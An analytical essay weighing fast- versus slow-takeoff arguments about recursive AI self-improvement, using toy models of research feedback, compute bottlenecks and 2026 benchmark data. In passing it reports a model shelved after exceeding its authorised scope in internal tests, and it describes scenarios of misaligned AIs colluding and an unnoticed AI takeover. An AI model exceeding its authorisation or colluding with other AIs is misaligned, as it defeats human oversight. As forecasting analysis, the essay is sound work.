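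OpenBrain's creators have largely accepted the point about leads. Eli Lifland, one of them, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they gave the story a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the story would have meant rewriting most of it. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and says they could have predicted it if they had guessed that compute wouldn't be very concentrated. He thinks OpenAI's early lead came mostly from being the first to use much more compute.

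AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story accordingly, giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors as it enters 2027, each only a month behind.

If the leader can move its cluster to a new method within weeks, as in the worked example, so can a rival that learns the method. In the original scenario, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A rival with the same number of chips would then trail by the time the secret lasted plus the time needed for one training run.

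Similar budgets limit how far one company gets ahead of the others, but they do not slow down the whole field. Suppose three laboratories make the same tenfold jump within two months of each other. None of them has much of a lead, yet AI has improved in a few months by as much as a year and a half of compute growth would bring. Similar budgets therefore support only the part of Christiano's conclusion that concerns rivals. To rule out a jump by the whole field, his argument also requires that laboratories find the useful intermediate systems and spend time on them.

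### A smooth index and a sudden score

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. The median model to take the lead has kept it for about seven weeks. The best score rises by about two points in that time, so laboratories have mostly been overtaking each other by small amounts. Models whose weights anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones. This is strong evidence that heavy competition has kept public leads short, as Christiano would have expected.

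ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September when run with the foundation's standard software, which is the fair comparison.

A steadily rising index and a sudden jump on one test can both be accurate. For example, an index might average 20 tests, where each test takes six months to go from 0% to 100% and a new one starts to rise every three months. Two tests would always be rising fast, but the average would rise by a steady 20 points a year. If the next test to rise measured something dangerous, its jump would barely show in the index.

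Individual scores can also exaggerate a smooth improvement. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an AI that gets each step right 59% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. If it improves to 95.5% per step, it completes the task about 63% of the time. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't calculate its scores this way, but the example shows how a much less dramatic change in an AI may produce a large jump in what it can finish.

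The same release gives a reason not to read too much into the score. GPT-6 Astra got 99.9% on the same day with different software around it, including features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 37-point difference didn't require a new model. It shows that a fairly small change can sometimes matter a great deal, as fast-takeoff proponents have been saying, but nobody produced it by devoting a computing cluster to a secret method.

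Shulman would have counted kinks in performance graphs in Yudkowsky's favour only if they came from a local discovery with much more impact than the transformer, not from scaling up inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that the discovery would have to be much bigger than the transformer. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't clearly meet Shulman's condition. It came in two large steps at two different companies, so methods or inputs both companies had seem a likelier explanation than a discovery at one of them.

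I think the record is good evidence against long leads but only moderate evidence against jumps. Shulman also said that software progress had been fairly continuous on measures such as game ratings and benchmark losses, without ten years of gains arriving in a single year. He said this was especially true of measures that matter to large markets. A jump as large as Sable's would be unusual by that standard, but one laboratory making a few months' worth of progress at once would not.

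### Models that the public can't use

Public benchmarks mostly compare models that companies have released, so a seven-week lead on them could be longer or shorter among unreleased models. Lifland expects a close race to shrink the gap between what a company has and what outsiders can see, presumably because a company that holds back a good model loses customers to one that doesn't.

AI companies withheld or restricted several models in 2026. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest category of cyber capability. It began a limited release of the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which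 had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at the end of September, and in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it still hadn't released.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the OpenBrain scenario, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, which looks right so far. It also means that customers are least likely to see a model's most dangerous abilities, and that a company can sell one product while keeping a much more capable version for a few people.

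These cases involved much less secrecy than OpenBrain's silo. OpenAI announced Astra's possible abilities about four weeks before the release began, and it published the unreleased model's mathematical results. Rivals and governments could learn roughly what existed even if they couldn't use it. The dates also don't show how far ahead OpenAI was, since other companies were presumably holding back models too. But they do show that a company can have a model for weeks or months before releasing it, which is enough to make public leaderboards a poor guide to a very fast takeoff.

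OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its safeguards. This is some evidence against the assumption that a laboratory will always rush to use its whole cluster for whatever comes next. But the hold was temporary, and a rival that did not pause would have gained time on OpenAI during it.

### Could a few weeks be enough?

A lead of seven weeks is small at the present rate of progress. In the OpenBrain scenario, overall progress in June 2027 is about five times faster than normal. At that speed, a seven-week lead would equal about ten points on Epoch's index, more than the improvement from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a company two months behind would lack about eight years of algorithmic progress.

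That calculation assumes the leader can keep progressing. AI Futures Project expects OpenBrain to reach the limits of its current approach soon after it reaches that speed. A follower could catch up while the leader looked for another approach, especially if the follower already knew which experiments had worked. A short lead is therefore most useful if the leader can do something decisive before reaching those limits.

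Both scenarios make this look much clearer than it is. In a reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier, a critic of the book, argues that no particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. She expects a wide range in which AIs are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. Rivals whose systems are only a few weeks behind are much better placed to respond, but only if they notice in time and their own systems are on their side. In the Sable story, nobody notices. In one ending of the OpenBrain scenario, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and make a deal with each other.

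In a few weeks, a company may also be able to cause a disaster but not prevent one. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending in which OpenBrain could slow down for longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make it realistic. In the good ending they published, the company has only a few months to make its AI safe and isn't sure it has succeeded. With two competitors a month behind, it would have even less time.

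A company also doesn't necessarily need a large technical lead to win. Lifland thinks that if a government picks a favourite among companies with similar AIs and uses its models for everything, the favourite can probably crush its competitors. The plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres would work in much the same way. A lead of a few weeks might be enough for the government to choose a company, and the government would then give it more compute than it could have bought.

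## Whether self-improvement has a threshold that spending does not smooth

The oldest reply to the argument from investment holds that the jump begins when AI takes over the work of improving AI, so smooth spending and smooth progress before then are weak evidence about what comes after. This reply does not require an overlooked method or a laboratory with a secret. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

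In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI's work on improving its own hardware or algorithms would add to its ability to make the next improvement. He began with the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. He said in a footnote that he only wanted a simple process to start from and did not intend an argument by analogy.

### The multiplication factor

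When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next generation. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900, then 810, then 729, and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky used this threshold to argue against Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. He wrote that "there is a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He accepted that the mediocre AI would come first, but thought it might be only a month or an hour earlier. He complained that Christiano was taking "before" to mean five years before.

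Suppose two piles start with a thousand neutrons each, and each generation multiplies the number by k. After 100 generations, the pile with k = 0.999 has about 905 neutrons and the pile with k = 1.001 has about 1,105, a fairly small gap. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has virtually none and the second has about 22 million. The threshold at k = 1 is real, but how abrupt it seems depends on how long a generation lasts.

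Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to let it run for 28 minutes and then shut it down. The doubling was slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946 by themselves. Yudkowsky points out that if they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

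The improvements an AI can make quickly are those that don't require new factories, such as rewriting its software or buying or stealing time on existing chips. Each new data centre built in the investment boom adds to the hardware an AI could use right away.

Yudkowsky also describes a case in which AI research gets so much harder that reinvestment soon yields almost nothing, and another in which k is only slightly above 1. He thinks the world economy has been in the second case for decades, since it reinvests what it produces and grows roughly exponentially. In that case, AI would raise the growth rate gradually. So for an explosion, k has to exceed 1 and the returns also have to be large or come back quickly.

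### Precursors below the threshold

Feedback can be powerful even below the threshold. Suppose that each unit of improvement in AI lets AI find k further units. One unit from human researchers leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is 1/(1−k), which is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 0.9, a laboratory would presumably notice that it was getting ten times as much progress from its human researchers as it would without the feedback.

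Fermi's instruments showed the same effect. Each time his team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new, higher value. Yudkowsky's pile at k = 0.999 would eventually multiply every neutron from outside a thousandfold, so it is a poor example of a precursor that does very little.

This also weakens Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano's argument that somebody would have raised half the money six months earlier for a slightly worse system. Yudkowsky replied that the AI of six months earlier would not have done 95% of a foom. That may be true, but an AI that multiplies a research staff's output by ten is still worth an enormous amount to its owner.

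How much warning people get depends on how fast k rises. If it rises by 0.01 a month, a laboratory has 40 months between AI that doubles its progress (k = 0.5) and AI that multiplies it by ten (k = 0.9), and ten more months before the threshold. If k jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 when the laboratory switches to a new model, nobody sees the tenfold stage. The formula also gives the total gain after all rounds of improvement are complete. At k = 0.99 that takes hundreds of rounds, so a laboratory moving quickly could pass the threshold before most of the hundredfold gain had appeared.

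Heavy spending makes these signs harder to read. Hiring more human researchers is like adding a stronger outside neutron source to the pile, which raises the neutron level in proportion but leaves k unchanged. A laboratory's progress might double because it did twice as much human research, or because k rose from 0.9 to 0.95, half the remaining distance to the threshold. The boom has increased research spending just as AI has begun to help with research, so outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

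Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone would recognise such signs. Christiano said that an observer of early humans could have seen the change coming (Christiano and colleagues). In his account, brains were growing unusually fast millions of years ago, culture was developing quickly hundreds of thousands of years ago, and by 20,000 years ago the change was obviously only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have predicted this without hindsight. He thought that anyone who forecast Moon landings 20,000 years ago would have met heavy resistance from people who reason as Christiano does, objecting that hominids could still eat only what their surroundings offered and that handaxes were unimpressive compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Both can be right, because an acceleration can be clear from the data while hardly anyone agrees about where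 it leads.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to know where the threshold was. In 2013 he put it well above a program that optimises other programs, since people can run one of those on itself without starting an explosion. He put it well below an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann that thinks faster and explores more ideas in parallel. He also took seriously the possibility that AI contributes very little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people, just as mice couldn't help redesign mice. Human researchers would then do nearly all the work until late in the process, and k would rise steeply at the end. This version of his view conflicts least with the boom, but it gets harder to hold as AI does more of the routine work in laboratories.

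### Christiano's crossover

Christiano compares speeds instead of looking for a threshold. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, just as culture overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not when it was infinitely fast. An AI that needs a year to double its abilities should come before one that needs ten seconds, and it will already have overtaken people by the time the faster one arrives.

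A week later, he gave a simple example in which human researchers double AI's output about once a year until AI can match that pace alone and takes over. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that three. If the times keep halving, all the remaining doublings fit into a single year.

Christiano thought this series unlikely, because people and AI working together should be faster than AI alone. But he called it coherent, and said it was the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him, provided that earlier AI had no physical impact on the economy. The crossover argument is therefore much stronger against a jump in an afternoon than against fast takeoff in general.

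He made a similar argument about how long a given AI would need to foom. He expected this time to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, an AI that could foom in two years would come about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours, and would finish long before the faster one existed.

The same guess gives a rough length for the takeoff, if a run can't benefit from better AI that others develop after it starts. The first run to finish would take about 17 months. A run that started a year before it would take about 35 months and finish five months after it. A run that started a year after it would take only nine months but finish more than three months behind. Christiano's smooth graph thus leads to a takeoff of about a year and a half.

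Yudkowsky expected the time an AI would need to foom on its own to drop sharply at some level of capability. He didn't believe that GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times as long to think as much later systems. In Ajeya Cotra's summary of the disagreement, current AI might never foom if left to itself, so the time it needs is infinite. At some point that time becomes finite, and Yudkowsky expected the first finite value to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. He also said that nobody would build the slowest self-improving AI, because it would be a large engineering project and uselessly slow. That supports Yudkowsky's view a little, since people may never see the slow systems that would make the change look gradual.

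Carl Shulman's account is closer to Christiano's. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that the self-improvement loop starts to matter when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50 or 100%. If software improvements had been doubling effective compute every eight months, they might then double it every four, and the better AI would provide a larger boost the next time. This doesn't require AI to do everything. Thousands of copies of a weaker AI might do the work of one person by making many attempts and voting on the answers.

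For the same reason, Shulman thinks human-level AI would come "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". Chip factories were already making tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each GPU did the work of 40 people or more, a research workforce in the tens of thousands would grow to hundreds of millions. If he is right, investors would see AI speeding up research before AGI, though perhaps not long before.

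### "Roughly as fast as the humans"

In response to the crossover, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could briefly translate "is roughly as fast as the humans" into his own way of thinking. He asked when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure AI progress in general, and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

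He has a point about early AI. He said GPT-3 could perhaps type faster than a person but was less complete and self-contained than a human civilisation. An AI may write code a thousand times as fast as a person but be useless at choosing experiments. If research needs both skills, removing either the people or the AI would stop it, and there is no good answer to which is faster.

But Christiano doesn't need that comparison. He asked when people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone, counting whatever bottlenecks remain, and that question has an answer even when people and AI depend on each other. He also asked why a self-contained population of AIs should make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that hominids had done so, and that a critical part of their jump came when they began to expand their own food supply. This is a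 real example of a feedback loop starting late, but it took many thousands of years, so it doesn't settle whether AI would need hours or years.

### A toy model

The multiplication factor leaves out the fact that research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. A small model can include it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of compute. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research workforce is proportional to C·A. As software improves, each further percentage gain takes more work, in proportion to A^β. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

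g = s·C·A^(1−β)

where s is a constant that sets the units. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β), so every doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last. The returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, are 1/β. The table gives the months that each doubling takes if the first takes six, and then with twice as much compute.

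| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | ends after about 20 months |
| β = 0.5, twice the compute | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | ends after about 10 months |
| β = 1.25 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | never ends |
| β = 1.25, twice the compute | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | never ends |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months. With β = 1.25, each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress keeps slowing down. The threshold is β = 1. Doubling the compute halves all the times in the table but leaves the ratio between one doubling and the next unchanged. A one-off increase in spending therefore makes the doublings happen sooner but doesn't change whether they speed up or slow down.

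This gives proponents of fast takeoff considerable support. A laboratory that had ten times as much compute when its AI took over research would go through the β = 0.5 series in two months instead of 20, so a boom beforehand would make the takeoff sharper. Christiano's mechanism, in which heavy investment uses up the easy gains, does less to counter this than one might expect, because β already accounts for research getting harder. It would smooth the takeoff only if human researchers had used up so many gains that difficulty then rose faster than the model assumes, or if little improvement remained to be found.

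The model also shows that crossing the threshold can make little difference for years. If β is 0.99, the series of doublings ends, but only after about 72 years. The eleventh doubling takes 5.6 months, against 6.4 months with β = 1.01, and nobody could tell the two cases apart for several years. The speed of takeoff depends on how far β is below 1 and how long the first doubling takes, not just on whether β is below 1.

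In Christiano's series, each step takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three). Taken literally, that means β = 0, so research doesn't get harder at all. He meant the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, but they imply more explosive growth than the β = 0.5 case.

The model also shows how a short lead could grow. Yudkowsky imagined a rival only seven days behind and thought that the gap in capability could become very large. With β = 0.5, efficiency is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the series ends. At the start of the 20 months, a week's lead makes the leader's software about 2% more efficient than its rival's. With 30 days left, it is about 50% more efficient, and with one day left, it is 64 times as efficient. The last figure comes from the part of the curve where the model is least reliable, and it assumes that the rival can't copy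 anything. Still, the calculation shows why competitors that are close before takeoff may not stay close during it.

The model is severely simplified. Nothing grows infinitely in finite time, so growth in the β = 0.5 case must stop at some limit, which the model doesn't specify. It holds β constant, although researchers might find progress easy for ten doublings and then very hard. It assumes a million AI researchers are a million times as productive as one, even though many would duplicate each other's work or have to wait for results. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could limit progress however many researchers there are.

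The assumption that compute is fixed matters most for the argument about money. If β is 1.25 but compute doubles every year, software progress stops slowing, and software eventually doubles every three months. Sustained investment can therefore turn slowing progress into fast, steady progress, but it doesn't produce an explosion unless the AI's own work makes compute grow faster.

The model's curve is smooth throughout, even where it becomes almost vertical. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy, mentioned in the first section, adds rising human investment and gradual automation, and its curve is also smooth. He guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and the model's median time for that increase was three years.

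### Does the last 1% matter?

The toy model assumes that AI does all the research from the start, but a laboratory would automate it in stages. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then takes 1−f times as long, so it speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f). The speedup is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The expression has the same form as the one for a pile below the threshold, but it involves no feedback, because f is only the share of people's original working time that AI has taken over.

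Christiano thinks that people will be improving the output only modestly by the time they leave the process, so their departure won't suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't very relevant to his view, and that it poorly described how cars replaced horses or how people dropped out of computer Go. In the formula, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up from 100 to infinity, but only because the formula assumes that AI takes no time at all. The table gives the speed-up when AI does its share 20, 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people did.

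| AI's speed on its share | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 times | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 91 | 1,000 |

If AI is 20 times as fast as people, removing the last 1% of human work speeds up research by less than a fifth, and Christiano is right. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, removing that 1% makes research 11 times faster, which supports Yudkowsky. But research would already be 91 times as fast as it was with people alone, so that jump would come in the middle of a takeoff that everyone in the laboratory had noticed, rather than out of ordinary progress.

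Even steady automation makes progress accelerate sharply. Suppose f, the share of research that AI does, rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, and AI does its share instantly. The first nine years bring about 23 years of progress at the old human rate. The next 11 months, as f goes from 90% to 99%, bring another 23 years of progress, and the five weeks after that bring the same again. In reality, faster research would probably speed up automation too. In this example, investors would have had years of growing benefits to pay for, and the final jump in progress would still happen very quickly.

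The formula works only if people can tell which 1% of the work AI can't do, so that a researcher can take it over. If people have to check everything, they still spend much of their old time, and f is far below 99%. Yudkowsky's self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is nearly worthless because nobody can step in at the right moment. If a trip involves 300 situations and the car gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about one trip in 20.

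The share also has to be measured in research time rather than in code. If writing code took up 30% of a laboratory's research time, AI that did all the coding instantly would make research only about 1.4 times as fast.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he was counting overall output, including any remaining bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper kept it from ever doubling. But a gatekeeper can also produce the kind of jump he considers unlikely. If human approval takes 5% of the original research time, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, even if AI could do all of it 1,000 times as fast without that step. If a laboratory then drops the requirement, its research speeds up about 50-fold at once. Christiano accepted this exception. He thought a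 hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

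## Whether compute spending limits or feeds automated AI research

The toy model in the previous section included a laboratory's growing number of AI researchers but left out the chips they would need for experiments. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but only enough spare chips for a few hundred experiments a month, most of them will be waiting for results. Progress would then go about as fast as the laboratory could buy chips, and spending would smooth the takeoff. But if better thinking can replace experiments, a shortage of chips won't slow the AI researchers.

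Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1. Suppose a laboratory's research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). The table gives the output after AI has multiplied the labour.

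| | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times the labour, same compute | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 100 times the labour, twice the compute | 3.9 | 14 | 33 |

If compute and labour are complements, a laboratory with unlimited free labour does only about twice as much research as before, and after that its output grows as fast as its compute. If they are substitutes, 100 times the labour multiplies output by 30, and doubling the chips adds only another 8%. In that case, laboratories could stop buying chips and the takeoff would go ahead at much the same speed.

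*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory whose computing capacity grew at that rate could roughly triple its research effort every year. Investors are already paying for that rapid growth, so automation would add little after the first doubling.

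Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a reason to expect larger gains. They argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is probably true, but it doesn't help their case much. In the example, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output to 18% with complements and to 43% with substitutes. The larger drop therefore occurs with complements, which is also the case where adding researchers raises output least.

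### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies behaved. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they could presumably use it in place of people.

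On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Calculations have become cheaper, but near-frontier experiments have become more expensive because frontier models have grown so quickly. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

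The two estimates imply different conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, whether one happens depends on the returns to software research, as in the toy model. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to get easier to improve as it gets better, by enough that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Random error doesn't explain the disagreement, because even with the larger of the reported standard errors, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it. But neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant over the whole period, and they admit that the second estimate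 could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap between their figures shows how little outsiders know about the most important number in the calculation.

It may also be hard to estimate σ from past data, because labour and compute have both grown. In the example, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% with complements and by 46% with substitutes, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. The two cases differ greatly only when labour grows many times over and compute doesn't, and no laboratory has been in that position yet.

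### How much a small experiment can teach

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. If that ratio stays fixed, the bottleneck remains, because the small tests must grow along with the frontier. The bottleneck would ease if AI researchers learned to predict full-scale results from a millionth of the compute, which would mean that labour was replacing experiments.

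Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but small experiments may reveal little about what works as models grow. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. This supports the concern about small experiments, because it means some improvements help mainly in large models.

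Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but improving A further has no effect. Doubling T then raises the ceiling fourfold. Under this formula, even a million brilliant automated researchers could not raise capability past the ceiling without more training compute.

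They also suggest why the real limit might be looser. Human researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger models because that is what companies were building. AI systems doing research with fixed compute could look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, although human researchers with few chips have had a strong incentive to find such algorithms for years.

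### Chips that laboratories already own

The boom may also have already paid for the compute that automated research would need. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading developers employ thousands of human researchers, so a developer's research labour could grow about a thousandfold.

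Those chips would supply the labour, but the laboratory would still need other chips for experiments. The effect of the boom depends on whether labour or compute was scarce beforehand. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the laboratory has already increased its experimental compute tenfold without hiring anyone. Multiplying its labour by 100 now raises output tenfold, whereas it would only have doubled output before the purchase. Heavy spending can therefore make the jump larger even if labour and compute are complements, because the laboratory has accumulated more chips than its human researchers could use well.

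The available growth rates suggest that this build-up is fairly slow. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If laboratories' experimental compute grew as fast as the world total, compute per employee rose by between 10% and 65% a year. A tenfold rise would take about four and a half years at the higher rate and about 24 years at the lower. If experiments must grow with the frontier models, there may be no build-up at all. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the stock of chips, so a company could own more hardware each year and still run fewer near-frontier experiments.

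### Returns to software research

If labour can replace experiments, software must still improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of improving it, which requires returns to software research (1/β in the toy model) above 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed evidence on how much research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They thought laboratories might also find ways around the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also published by the research group Forethought, still calls compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

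Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in work for Epoch AI that Chan and colleagues cite, used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns at those levels would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down. In the toy model, with a first doubling of six months, the tenfold speedup takes about 19 months at 1.9 but just over four years at 1.2, so only the higher estimate looks much like a fast takeoff, though both are above the threshold.

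The need for compute can make even the higher estimate of returns too low for an explosion. In the middle case, where σ is 1, labour contributes a fixed share of research effort and compute contributes the rest. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is then that returns multiplied by labour's share exceed 1. Labour must therefore contribute more than about 53% if returns are 1.9, and more than about 83% if they are 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is similar, even returns of 1.9 give a product of only about 0.6.

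Davidson and Houlden extended Eth and Davidson's analysis to ask how far an explosion would go before it ran out of possible improvements. They judge that it has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from software and hardware together, although the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone. Davidson and Houlden take the idea seriously, but even they think the ten-year version is unlikely.

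The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower. He objects that earlier models assume enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own returns, and an explosion happens only if both exceed 1. If capability lags, the tasks left to humans delay the research, while lagging efficiency means the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

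Tadepalli estimated capability returns using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. He combined this trend with the distribution of task lengths and got capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency returns, he used existing estimates and got 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

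Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and he says it doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. Those shortages are the most important objection here, and the 49% assumes they don't occur, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. As in the toy model, a larger budget would only make an explosion happen sooner.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

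Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, examined whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds the same. They estimate the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of research effort therefore doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

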